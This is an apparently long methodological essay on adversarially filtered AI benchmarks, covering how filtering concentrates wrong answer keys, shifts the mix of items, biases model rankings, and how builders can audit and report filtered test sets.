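The first check takes little effort and can reveal a lot. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks for identifying which step caused an AI agent to fail at a task. Where few failures have a real decisive step, choosing the last step every time is almost always right.

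There is no agreed score at which a builder should filter again, but the threshold should be further above chance than sampling error would explain. For a test with *N* items and chance level *c*, a guesser's score will usually fall within 2√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*N*) of chance. With 1,000 four-choice items, that is 2.7 percentage points. A score further below chance than this also needs attention, because someone could beat chance by avoiding the baseline's answers.

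The shortcut should also be large enough to affect the comparisons the test is for. On Who-did-What, the passage-only reader beat chance by 20 points, while the four neural readers in the original paper differed by only 11 points, from 53% to 64%. Differences in how well they exploited the passage alone could account for their whole ranking, which would have been a good reason to filter again. Beating chance by three points would matter much less on a test meant to separate models 20 points apart.

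Before removing anything, the builder should read a sample of the solved items. Items that the model solved through a repeated pattern in the answers, or because one answer choice stood out from the others, should be repaired or removed. If the model inferred the missing question or used knowledge that the test is meant to measure, removing the items would make the test worse.

The builder can test whether existing models use the shortcut by editing the part that the partial-input model did not see so that the right answer changes. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* did this with 600 items that a shallow model had solved. In one, a girl walking an ox in a green field became a girl riding it through the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true. The full model got between 75% and 90% right for seven of the eight kinds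 of change, and 42% for the other. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes the reverse edit, for models that look for an agent's mistake. This edit moves a misleading cue but not the mistake, so a changed answer must come from the cue. If models pass such tests, their current scores are more trustworthy, but later models could still learn the shortcut.

If a baseline scores well on the filtered set and the builder then uses it to filter again, its low score afterwards is no longer independent evidence that the shortcuts are gone. The builder should therefore keep at least one strong partial-input model out of every filtering round and run it only on the version intended for release.

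## Checking that the surviving items have correct, agreed answers

A filter model can be marked wrong on an item because the item is too hard for it, or because its answer is right and the answer key is wrong. Filtering keeps both kinds of item. A better filter model gets more of the hard items right, so items with wrong keys make up a larger share of those that remain.

Suppose a pool has 10,000 items and the answer key is wrong for 300 of them, or 3%. The filter model answers 90% of the 9,700 correctly keyed items correctly and matches the wrong key on 10% of the miskeyed ones. If the builder removes every item where the model's answer matches the key, 970 correctly keyed items and 270 miskeyed ones remain, so 22% of the test is now miskeyed. If the model instead answered 98% of the correctly keyed items correctly, only 194 of them would remain, along with the same 270 miskeyed ones.

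| Filter model's accuracy on sound items | Wrong keys it matches | Sound items left | Faulty items left | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 3,880 | 200 | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 970 | 270 | 22% |
| 98% | 10% | 194 | 270 | 58% |

The first row roughly matches how a shallow rule would perform on three-choice items. Filtering with weak baselines therefore adds few errors, and even fewer if the builder keeps some of the solved items, as in Who-did-What.

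In general, let *e* be the share of wrong keys in the pool, *a* the filter model's accuracy on sound items and *m* the share of wrong keys it matches. The faulty share afterwards is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)].

Filtering multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound items by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *a*), which is 9 for the 90% model and 45 for the 98% model. Adding a second filter model can raise the ratio further. If two 90% models make independent errors and the builder keeps only the items that both fail, about 97 sound items and 243 faulty ones remain, so 71% of the remaining items are faulty.

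Wrong keys also limit scores. On the set with 22% faulty items, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 78%.

### Agreement among annotators

Phang and colleagues looked for this effect in MultiNLI and SNLI, the two sets of sentence pairs. They filtered parts of both sets in which five people had labelled each item and the majority label counted as the correct answer. They did this with 18 different models and measured how much the labellers agreed on the items that remained.

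| Average agreement | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Kept by the weakest filter model | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| Kept by the strongest filter model | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Removed by the strongest model in the first round | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Removed by the strongest model in later rounds | 74.3% | 72.3% |

The drop in agreement is larger than it looks, because both datasets accepted an item only if at least three of the five people agreed, so agreement could not fall below 60%. An average of 73.2% means that about 3.7 people in five chose the recorded answer, compared with 4.4 before filtering. Agreement was higher only among the easy items removed in the first round. The items removed in later rounds had agreement about as low as the items kept.

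When people disagree about an item, the answer key may be wrong, the item may have more than one defensible answer, or it may be so hard that some people get it wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell which explained their result. The difference matters because a builder should correct a wrong key, keep a hard item, and reword an ambiguous one, drop it, or score it differently.

Some of the SNLI items that AFLite kept look ambiguous. Le Bras and colleagues print one in which the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the second is "A man giving a speech". The recorded answer is that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. This is defensible, since he might be reading out a notice, but many careful readers would say it follows.

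When annotators disagree about an item, the answer key depends partly on who happened to label it. If 60% of all annotators would choose one answer and 40% another, a majority of five will pick the less popular answer about 32% of the time. A model marked wrong on the item may have given the answer that a different five annotators would have chosen.

Le Bras and colleagues also report that human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% on the original items to 77.8% on those left after AFLite filtered them with RoBERTa's features. That is a fall of 10 points, compared with 30 for RoBERTa. When AFLite used features from the weaker models BERT and ESIM, human accuracy was 80.3% and 82.3%, respectively. They regard the smaller human drop as a sign that the remaining items are only somewhat harder for people, and concede that AFLite may have removed some items that were simply easy.

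Le Bras and colleagues calculated human accuracy from the five labels that came with SNLI, without having anyone take the filtered test. Their figure for the full set matches the agreement rate that Phang and colleagues found, so the two are probably the same measurement. It reflects how often an annotator agreed with a majority that included that annotator's own vote. It doesn't measure whether a careful person would reach the recorded answer, or whether that answer is right.

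### When a filter removes wrong answers

AFLite can also remove mislabeled items. In one version of their artificial two-ring data, Le Bras and colleagues flipped the labels of some points whose extra features gave away the answer, and AFLite removed most of the flipped points.

They do not explain why, but the way they made the data suggests two possible reasons. If the extra features matched the flipped label, a classifier could predict that label as easily as it predicted the correct labels of other points, and AFLite would remove the flipped point as too predictable. If the features matched the original label, the flipped labels would have been hard to predict at first. But in this experiment AFLite removed one point at a time and trained 128 new classifiers before each removal. As it removed the correctly labelled points with those features, the flipped ones would have made up a growing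 share of those left, until the classifiers learned the reversed pattern.

On either explanation, AFLite removed the mislabeled items because something in the data predicted their wrong labels. Real answer keys can also contain predictable errors, for example when a program assigns answers by a faulty rule. But nothing in an item predicts an isolated error, such as an expert's miscalculation, so a filter will usually keep the item.

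### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes using leading models to filter questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every proposed question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, because that model might have guessed.

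Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models could not answer, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the later version of the paper, 6,000 of these became candidates for the 2,500 public questions and a private held-out set.

Even a low error rate among the proposals could have produced a much higher one among the questions sent for review. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers, and nearly all of those got past the models, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent for review. This is a rough illustration, since some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question. A contributor who had made an honest mistake in the answer would have found it unusually easy to write a question that every model failed. The rewards did not discourage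 such mistakes. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

Human review was the main safeguard, but it was not designed to check every answer. Contributors had to supply a detailed solution, and people with graduate degrees reviewed each question one to three times in the first round. The organisers expected each review to take three to five minutes. Reviewers judged whether a question was difficult, precise and original, but did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In a second round, organisers and selected reviewers used this feedback to choose the best questions.

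Before release, the organisers had experts check the answers to a sample of 300 questions. They used the results to identify types of question that often caused problems, such as those that depended on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar ones. They then audited a fresh sample of 300. Where a reviewer disagreed with the answer key, the question's author could reply. The final estimate was that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public set, though with a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 11% and 20%.

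After the release, the organisers paid for reports of errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool and removed those that were easy to find online.

In July 2025 the AI research organisation FutureHouse announced that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues responded with a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if they had flagged every question on which a single expert dissented, a rule they describe as close to FutureHouse's method.

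They give three reasons for preferring the lower figure. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily check. And some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer should not reject them for lacking a perfect answer.

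The first reason is good, and it implies that a single reviewer will overcount errors. The second is weaker, because if only the contributor can confirm an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that gives a different one is wrong. The right of reply may also lower the figure somewhat, since authors have an interest in defending their questions. None of these percentages is strictly a rate of wrong answer keys, because experts can disagree with a correct answer or share a contributor's mistake.

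Physics questions have similar problems. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of them and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer, which they reported to the organisers. They had selected short-answer questions that needed several steps of reasoning and no image, rather than a random sample, and such questions may be especially prone to errors.

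They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One was about the fatigue life of a material, which requires a value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer uses 10⁷ cycles, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, and a model that used 10⁶ would be marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

It is unclear how many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam come from the screening. Expert questions are hard to write, and some would have had wrong answers even without it. Phan and colleagues do not report an audit of the questions that the models solved, so their error rate can't be compared with that of the surviving questions. They have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update as people report errors and add questions.

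### Answering the questions again without the key

The most direct check is to have qualified people answer a sample of items without seeing the recorded answers, because someone who sees a recorded answer first may find a way to justify it. Yeadon and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind when they asked seven language models to look for errors in worked solutions. For 82 solutions that reached a wrong answer, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often when told that the wrong answer was correct than when given the actual correct answer. For 50 sound solutions, giving the models a false "correct" answer that conflicted with the solution made them report an error 58 points more often. People may be less easily swayed, but the result is a good reason not to show the recorded answers to human or AI reviewers.

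At least two people should answer each item independently, with the option of saying that it has no single answer. If they agree with each other but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree, the builder can then show them the recorded solution. If an expert then finds a mistake in their own work, the item is hard, but if they can still defend a different answer, it is probably ambiguous. Whoever settles the remaining disputes should not know which answer came from the key. Yeadon and colleagues similarly hid the source of each proposed label when they combined labels from physicists and AI models.

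The sample should mix removed and kept items so that annotators can't tell which are which. In the example with a 90% filter model, 200 of the kept items would contain about 44 wrong keys, while 200 of the removed items would probably contain one or none, which would show that the filter had concentrated the errors. Similar rates in both groups would suggest a problem with the whole pool. Checking removed items can also reveal wrong keys that the filter model matched, perhaps because the faulty answers were in its training data.

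If the error rate among the kept items is high, the builder should check all of them instead of a sample. This is still less work than checking the whole pool, since only 1,240 of the 10,000 items are left. LAMBADA did this in effect, by keeping a passage only if two readers in a row guessed the recorded word.

A corrected item should then go through the filter again. Many of the 270 faulty items in the example survived only because the model gave the right answer and the faulty key marked it wrong. Once the builder fixes the keys, the model will solve these items, so they should be removed. If they all stayed in, the model could score as much as 22% on a test meant to exclude every item it can solve.

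### Finding wrong keys from models' answers

Expert time is expensive, so it helps to know which items to check first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for items that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones do. Suppose 30% of models match the answer key on each of two items. On the first item, 10% of weak models, 20% of middling ones and 60% of strong ones match it. On the second, the figures are 55%, 25% and 10%. The first item is probably just hard, but the second probably has a wrong key.

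**Item response theory**, a method from educational testing, turns this idea into a formula. It estimates the ability of each model and the properties of each item from a table of right and wrong answers. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the probability that a model matches the key is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the probability changes with ability. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c* and a very strong one with probability *d*. For a sound item *d* should be close to 1, and for an item with a wrong key it should be close to 0. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. They flag the item if the second curve fits the models' answers better.

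The method flagged 874 of about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Of the 200 items it flagged most strongly, 95% were mislabelled, not counting items with no objectively best answer. Of all the flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. A much simpler method ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key, and it was right for 91.5% of its top 200. Counting disagreement among all the models was right for only 73.5%. A builder without the time to fit curves can therefore get most of the benefit by ranking items with a few strong models.

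These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which decided which items were mislabelled after considering the judgements of several strong models. Land and Bikel did not have human experts check each item. If strong models share a misconception about a question, they will disagree with a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may then wrongly mark that key as incorrect. Land and Bikel treated all the keys in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, as correct because they are hard to judge without specialist knowledge. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on expert questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam.

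Reading the flagged items showed that many errors came from the way a benchmark was built. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better wrongly stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. An automatic judge had apparently rated it higher because of its length. Other errors had carried over unchanged from an older benchmark into a newer one. Anyone filtering an existing dataset should therefore first look for published corrections to it.

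The method works better on an unfiltered pool than on a filtered set. It needs some models to match the key and others to miss it, but a strict filter keeps only items that all the filter models fail. Land and Bikel left out 1,685 items on which every model except the specialised reward models gave the same answer, because such items show no trend. A builder should therefore run the method before filtering, or on the filtered set with newer and more varied models. Even then, the method may flag an item because it is too hard for all the models tested, so a person should check the item before changing its key or deleting it.

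Frequent agreement with answer keys known to be wrong suggests that a model was trained on the benchmark or tuned to it, since little else would explain so many matches. On the flagged items in benchmarks of people's preferences, one reward model (a system trained to predict which of two answers people prefer) agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. A model like this would be a poor filter, because it would remove some of the faulty items for the wrong reason and make the remaining set look cleaner than it is.

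### Scoring items on which people disagree

Some items will still have no single agreed answer after these checks. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for them and scoring models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers. For example, if 60 of 100 people say that one sentence follows from another and 40 say that it neither follows from nor contradicts it, a model that gives those answers probabilities of 55% and 45% should score much better than one that gives them 5% and 95%. Ordinary scoring, which checks only the most probable answer, would pass the first model and fail the second, but it would also fail a model that gave 48% and 52%, which is also close to the human split.

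SNLI's five labels per item are too few to estimate what share of annotators would agree on an answer. A three-to-two vote is consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of all annotators favoring the winning label. Collecting 100 labels for every item would be expensive, but a builder needs that many only for items on which the first few annotators disagree.

This kind of scoring makes sense when ordinary readers' judgement is the standard, as it is for SNLI. It would be a mistake on a physics test, where many people may choose the same wrong answer. The builder of a physics test can instead accept every answer that experts can defend, or add the missing assumption to the question. The fatigue question, for example, would have a single answer if it gave the maximum number of cycles.

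## Measuring how the mix of items has changed

Filtering removes some kinds of item more than others, so a filtered test can rank models differently from the original pool even when all the recorded answers are right. To measure how the mix has changed, a builder can sort the pool into groups, such as items that a baseline solves or questions on one topic, and compare each group's share of the items before and after filtering.

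If group *g* makes up a share *p*(*g*) of the pool and has keep rate α(*g*), its share of the filtered set is

*q*(*g*) = *p*(*g*) α(*g*) / Σ *p*(*h*) α(*h*), summed over all groups *h*.

The denominator is the fraction of the pool that the filter keeps. In the earlier example, the filter kept 600 of 1,000 items, dropping the 400 that both baselines solve. It kept every item that neither baseline solves, so the share of these items rose from 20% to 0.2/0.6, or 33%.

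### How the mix can change which model leads

Suppose two models, M and N, take both versions of the test.

| Items solved by | Pool | Filtered set | M's accuracy | N's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both baselines | 400 | 0 | 95% | 80% |
| one baseline | 400 | 400 | 80% | 80% |
| neither | 200 | 200 | 50% | 60% |
| **Whole pool** | 1,000 | | 80% | 76% |
| **Whole filtered set** | | 600 | 70% | 73% |

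M leads on the pool and N leads on the filtered set, although neither model has changed. M scores 15 points higher than N on the items that both baselines solve and 10 points lower on the items that neither solves. M therefore leads on any mix of the two groups with more than two thirds as many solved items as unsolved ones.

The pool scores estimate how often each model would be right on a new item from the same source, while the filtered scores estimate this for items chosen so that neither baseline beats chance. The pool scores are therefore more useful for choosing a model to answer questions like those in the pool, and the filtered scores for studying how models perform when the baselines' shortcuts fail.

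M's lead on the items that both baselines solve may come from shortcuts or from good reading, and the scores cannot show which.

Published scores on the ARC science questions show a similar reversal. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* reports that a Gated-Attention Reader scores 43.9% on the Easy Set and 30.1% on the Challenge Set, while a retrieval system from Clark and colleagues scores 62.6% and 20.3%. The Gated-Attention Reader leads by 10 points on the Challenge Set, but the retrieval system leads by 49% to 39% on the two sets combined, weighted by size. This is an extreme case, because the retrieval system closely resembles one of the two filters that defined the Challenge Set.

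### Recovering the score on the full pool

If the builder kept some items from every group, and chose them at random within each group, anyone who knows the keep rates can undo the change in the mix. An item from a group with keep rate α stands for 1/α items in the pool, so it should count 1/α times:

estimated pool accuracy = [Σ *c*(*i*)/α(*i*)] / [Σ 1/α(*i*)], summed over the kept items *i*,

where *c*(*i*) is 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly and 0 if not.

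Thinning the solved items evenly, one of the alternatives to the best solution in the earlier example, meets this condition. It keeps a fifth of the items that at least one baseline solves and all of the others, which leaves 80 that both solve, 80 that one solves and 200 that neither solves. M would get about 76 + 64 + 100 = 240 of the 360 right, or 67%, and N would get 64 + 64 + 120 = 248, or 69%. If each item that a baseline solves counts five times, M gets 380 + 320 + 100 = 800 out of 1,000 and N gets 760, which match their pool scores of 80% and 76%.

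Researchers use corrections of this kind in active testing, which reduces labelling costs by having a model help choose the test items that people label. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that this choice biases the measured score, and that such bias does far more harm in testing than in training. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that a plain average over the selected items is biased. People who build filtered tests also use models to select items, but they usually don't correct for the bias.

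*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the correction's weights add random error. If the builder had kept only 4 of the 400 items that both baselines solve, each would have a weight of 100, and one extra mistake would lower a model's estimated accuracy by ten points.

Weighting can't make up for a group that the builder removed entirely. The 600 items that the best solution keeps show only that M's accuracy on the pool is between 42% and 82%, and N's between 44% and 84%. To find out which is ahead, the builder would have to run both models on some of the removed items. A random sample of 100 would be enough, with each item counted four times. M would get about 95 of them right, so its estimated accuracy on the pool would be (420 + 380)/1,000, or 80%.

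Most published filters have this problem. LAMBADA's automatic filter and ARC's filter keep or remove each item based on its own score or answers, so whole groups have a keep rate of zero. Who-did-What's rule chooses items at random within groups, but its keep rates are unpublished and some are probably zero. For all of these tests, learning about the full pool requires the removed items or a control set.

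### The answers in LAMBADA

The mix of answers in LAMBADA changed a great deal. Paperno and colleagues found that 48% of the answers are proper nouns, 37% are common nouns and 7.7% are verbs. The answer occurs earlier in the passage in more than 80% of the items, compared with under 15% in a random sample of 5,000 of the passages that they had shown to the human guessers. Proper nouns were also much rarer in that sample.

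The language-model filter cannot have caused this difference, because the passages shown to the guessers had already passed it. Chu and colleagues found that the share was 14.1% in the unfiltered control set. It therefore hardly changed when the models filtered the passages, but rose more than fivefold when people did.

The two papers may have counted matches differently. Paperno and colleagues counted a match if the passage contained the word or its dictionary form, so "sign" would match "signs". Chu and colleagues do not mention dictionary forms. On LAMBADA the two counts nearly agree, at about 84% and 83%, partly because nearly half the answers are names, which seldom change form. In ordinary passages, with more verbs, the looser count could be noticeably higher than 14.1%. In that case, the automatic filter would have slightly lowered the share of repeated words, and the human stages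 would have had to raise it even more.

The share formula also gives rough keep rates for the human stages, which kept about 4% of all passages. If the share of passages that contain the answer rose from 15% to 84%, these stages kept about 22% of such passages (0.04 × 0.84/0.15) and less than 1% of the others (0.04 × 0.16/0.85).

The two human checks explain most of the difference. People can often guess a character's name from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone, provided the passage has already mentioned the name. Paperno and colleagues confirmed that every proper-noun answer occurs in its passage. The last sentence tends to be enough for people to guess common verbs and adverbs such as "ask" and "now", while even the whole passage is not enough for less predictable adverbs such as "innocently".

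The automatic filter may still have affected the mix indirectly. The annotator who tried 100 control items for Chu and colleagues guessed 30 of the 88 words that were not in the passage. Many of these were presumably guessable from the nearby text, so the models would have removed them before the human stages. But the people who saw only the last sentence were there to catch the same words, so without the automatic filter LAMBADA would probably have a similar mix but would have cost more to build.

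The change affects what a gain on LAMBADA means. Hoang, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension*, gave a neural reader extra information and training to help it track the people in a passage. Its accuracy on the development items rose from 56.0% to 60.2%. On answers that are named entities, mainly people, it rose from 75.2% to 82.0%. If these are 48% of the answers, accuracy on the rest rose only from about 38% to 40%, and names account for nearly four fifths of the overall gain. The gain would probably be smaller on text where fewer of the missing words are names.

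### ARC Easy and ARC Challenge

ARC should be the best dataset for measuring how a filter changes the mix of questions, because Clark and colleagues published both the questions they kept (the Challenge Set) and the ones they set aside (the Easy Set). By their figures, the mix of school grades differs little between the two sets. Eighth-grade questions, for example, make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set. Answer choices are about a third longer in the Challenge Set, averaging 4.9 words compared with 3.7.

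Comparisons of question types are harder to find. Clark and colleagues classified 100 questions by the knowledge and reasoning they require, and Boratko and colleagues classified 192, but both samples came only from the Challenge Set. The results therefore don't show how the questions the filter kept differ from those it removed.

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* covers both the Easy and Challenge sets. The researchers labelled 60 questions from each set, half of them easy and half hard according to their own heuristics. They first checked whether the textbook passage supplied with each question gave the answer. It did not for 10 of the Easy questions and 24 of the Challenge questions. They dropped these and a few ambiguous questions, then recorded the main skill needed for each remaining question. The table combines the easy and hard halves of each set.

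| Main skill | Easy Set (49 questions) | Challenge Set (34 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words with the passage | 31 (63%) | 8 (24%) |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 8 (16%) | 9 (26%) |
| Using outside knowledge | 9 (18%) | 14 (41%) |
| Mathematics or logic | 1 (2%) | 3 (9%) |

The halves differ in size in the full sets, but correcting for this changes no percentage by more than about three points. The drop in word matching is too large to be an accident of sampling, and filters based on search and word statistics would be expected to produce it. The other differences are less certain with so few questions. After adjusting for the sizes of the two sets, the Challenge Set kept roughly 11% of the word-matching questions and 44% of those that need outside knowledge. The filter therefore changed the mix in the direction Clark and colleagues wanted, though about a quarter of the Challenge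 questions in this sample still needed only word matching.

Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, used GPT-4o to find questions that are hard to answer without seeing all the choices. One example asks which of several things has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is right if the other choices are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if one of them is a horse. Such questions make up 21% of the Easy Set and 31% of the Challenge Set. This difference was probably unintended, and a likely reason for it is that both filters score each choice separately, which makes them bad at comparisons.

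This mattered for years because many developers also tested their language models by scoring each choice separately. Llama 3.1 70B gets 64% of the Challenge Set right under that method and 93% when it sees all the choices together. The change helps much less on the Easy Set, so the gap between the two sets shrinks by as much as a factor of six. Borchmann concludes that the Challenge Set seemed hard for modern models mainly because of how people ran the test. The comparison questions explain only part of the 29-point gain. If they explained all of it, the model would have to fail nearly all of them when the choices are scored separately and solve them when it sees the choices together.

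The mix of topics could be compared too. In *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams*, Xu, Jansen and colleagues (2019) labelled all 7,787 ARC questions by topic, but published each topic's share only for the whole collection. Calculating the shares separately for the Easy and Challenge sets would take little work. A system based on BERT scored 62% on their 74 development questions about weather and 44% on the 54 about food chains, so a filter that shifted the balance of topics would shift the scores.

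### Losing the skills that the filter model already has

Bowman and Dahl see this kind of change as a basic flaw in adversarial filtering. They argue that if one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the whole task. So the benchmark must cover the full range of language and skills the task involves, including those the filter model already handles, which filtering tends to remove.

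If N failed all 400 items that both baselines solve, its accuracy on the example pool would fall from 76% to 44%. Its score on the filtered set would still be 73%, so nobody could detect the failure from the filtered set alone.

Phang and colleagues found that stronger filter models left fewer items in Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two tests of common sense, but the number left in MultiNLI and SNLI did not vary consistently with the model's strength. A count of items also cannot show which skills the filtered sets no longer test.

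Filtering can also remove common cases simply because they are common. *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (2022) tracked the ten most frequent entities in the responses of a training set. The more frequent an entity was, the more examples the filter removed, and the most frequent one lost almost 5,000 examples in three rounds. The researchers welcome this because a flatter distribution makes a model less likely to favour frequent answers. That is a sensible aim for training data, but in a test the same flattening would give common cases less weight than they have in use.

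Paperno and colleagues answered this type of objection before Bowman and Dahl raised it. They built LAMBADA from harder-than-average passages, but wrote that "the average case should not be disregarded either", since a language model should handle both. They therefore trained their models on ordinary text and also tested them on an unfiltered control set. On this view, the hard set supplements ordinary testing and does not need to cover every skill by itself.

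The reply works if people report both scores. The two can differ greatly. The best reader that Chu and colleagues tested scored 49% on LAMBADA but 9% on the control set. Bowman and Dahl would probably accept this arrangement, since they suggest that frequent testing on a conventional benchmark could be combined with occasional adversarial competitions. But they also point out that SuperGLUE, a popular collection of language tests, requires its users to run an extra test for gender bias, and a large majority of papers that report SuperGLUE results leave that score out. Papers could easily leave out control-set scores too.

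The unfiltered pool is also an imperfect standard. Its mix depends on where the builder found the items, and Bowman and Dahl complain that ordinary datasets contain too many repetitive, easy cases. Reweighting a score to match the pool's mix shows how a model would do on that pool, which is useful only if the pool resembles the task.

### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the list of removed items, with each filter model's answer to every item in the pool. Anyone can then calculate the keep rates, test new models on the missing groups and look for changes the builder did not think of. Borchmann could find the extra comparison questions years later because Clark and colleagues had released the Easy Set. If the test has to stay private, the builder can keep the removed items private too and publish models' scores on them.

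The builder should also state the keep rate of each group and whether the kept items were chosen at random within the group. If they were, and no rate is zero, readers can calculate the pool accuracy. Keeping even a tenth of the items in groups that the filter would otherwise delete makes this possible, but it raises the baselines' scores, so the builder may prefer to put those items in a separate file.

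A control set is the next best option when there are too many removed items to release or check. It should go through the same answer checks as the filtered set. If the builder uses both automatic and human filters, as with LAMBADA, a second control set taken between the two stages would separate their effects.

Finally, the builder should report each type of item's share of the set before and after filtering, and models' accuracy on each type. The types should include the skills that the test is meant to measure and anything that the filter is likely to favour. People must also be able to recognise the types reliably. Boratko and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well about the knowledge a question requires, but no better than chance about the reasoning. Agreement between Xu and colleagues' two annotators was 0.85 with nine broad topics and 0.58 with 406 narrow ones, on a scale where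 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A few broad types are better than many fine ones. The annotators should not know which items the filter kept. About 500 labelled items from each set are enough to tell a share of 15% from one of 20%.

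## Comparing models on a filtered set

Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are independent. If a builder keeps only the 200 items that the first model missed, the first model scores 0% on them and the second scores about 80%. Filtering with the second model would reverse the scores. The models are equally accurate on the full set, so the gap comes from the choice of filter model.

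Real models share many errors, which narrows the gap. If the second model had also missed 120 of those 200 items, it would score 40%, but the first would still score zero.

This bias does no harm when the filter model is only a shallow rule. Who-did-What filtered its questions so that the name-counting rule would score badly. The bias matters when the filter model, or a closely related model, is one of the models people want to compare.

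### Luck in the selecting run

Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a filter keeps some items that the model missed only by chance. Suppose a model solves 600 of 1,000 items with probability 0.9 and the other 400 with probability 0.3. On a single run it misses about 60 of the easier items and 280 of the harder ones, and the builder keeps these 340. On a second run, the same model will solve about 54 of the easier items and 84 of the harder ones, or 41% of the filtered set. Someone who compared this score with the 0% from the first run might mistakenly credit a new prompt or a minor update with a gain of 41 points.

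Selecting on several attempts reduces the luck.

| Items kept | Easier items | Harder items | Score on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed on one attempt | 60 | 280 | 41% |
| Missed on at least two of three | 17 | 314 | 33% |
| Missed on at least three of five | 5 | 335 | 31% |

The set stays about the same size, but nearly all of it is now hard for the model. The attempts used to select the items still underestimate the model's score. With three attempts, the model averages 19% over those attempts on the kept items, but 33% on a new run.

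A model's results on individual questions can vary a lot between runs even when its total score does not. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of AI agents that use a geochemistry simulator, reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on the same 200 questions. The model was right every time on 42 questions and wrong every time on 40. On the other 118, or 59%, it was right in some runs and wrong in others, although the standard deviation of its total score was only 4.1 points.

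*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) shows how much such luck can distort a conclusion. It reanalyses a benchmark that compares agents' results with and without written guidance, called skills. In the cases where a skill seemed to make results worse, the average loss was 56.2 points on the attempts used to select those cases, but only 9.9 points on attempts held back for checking.

A builder should therefore select items based on several attempts at each, never report the scores from those attempts, and run every model again on the finished set. The new runs remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the effect of the filter model's lasting weaknesses. If the filter model has a fact wrong, it will probably miss the same question every time, while an equally good model with different gaps may answer it correctly.

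### Rankings under 18 filter models

Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of filter model affects rankings. They filtered the test items of MultiNLI, SNLI, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA with each of 18 models in turn, using their version of AFLite, and then scored all 18 models on each filtered set. For filtering, they trained a copy of each model on only part of the training data. They trained separate copies for scoring, so the scores did not come from the runs that selected the items. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

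Even so, models did worse on sets filtered with their own base model. All but the weakest, which could not fall any further, dropped several places in the ranking, and no model rose on any of the four datasets. If the changes had been random, models in the middle of the ranking would have risen about as often as they fell. Training a new copy of a model is evidently not enough to remove the bias, because copies of the same base model share many weaknesses.

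The order of the other models also depended on the filter. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. On MultiNLI and SNLI, filtering with the strongest models greatly changed the ranking.

One interpretation is that filtering distorts the measurement, because each filter model leaves a set that suits some models better than others. Another is that strong filters leave items so hard that all models score close to chance, so small differences decide the order. With strong filters, scores on both MultiNLI and SNLI fell to between about 35% and 45%, not far above the chance level of 33%. If 18 models are spread evenly over ten points, adjacent models are about 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 items, each score has a sampling error of about three points either way, so much of the order would be random.

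Even before filtering, seven of the models scored between 89.1% and 90.8% on MultiNLI, so a model could fall several places in the ranking without losing much accuracy relative to the others.

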